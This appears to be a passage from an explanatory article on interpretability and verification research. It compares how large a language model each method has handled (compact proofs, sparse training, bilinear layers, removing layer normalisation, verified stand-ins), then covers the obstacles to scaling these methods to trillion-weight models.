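| Approach | Largest language model | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | one attention layer | minimum accuracy over all inputs |
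| Weight-sparse training | tens of millions of nonzero weights | readable circuits for simple tasks |
| Bilinear layers | 335 million weights; 1.1 billion after conversion | an exact quadratic form for each layer |
| Removing layer normalisation | 1.5 billion weights | exact direct contributions to the output |
| Verified stand-ins | 2.6 billion weights | error limits for one layer near given sentences |

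Kimi K2, an open language model released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model in the table.

Verifying one layer of GPT-2 for one sentence took Ladner and Althoff about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. To cover the whole model, they would also have to show that every possible output of one block lies inside the box of inputs they verified for the next. At layer 6, their box is about five times too small. Enlarging it would weaken the error limits, and each block's error margin would add to those of earlier blocks. They suggest retraining the model, as well as the stand-ins, to make its outputs easier to bound.

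Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to look for the same circuits in more capable models. To save computation, they also propose training a sparse counterpart of a large model on one narrow subject, such as deception. Researchers would still need to establish how closely the counterpart matches the large model, including on inputs outside the counterpart's training data.
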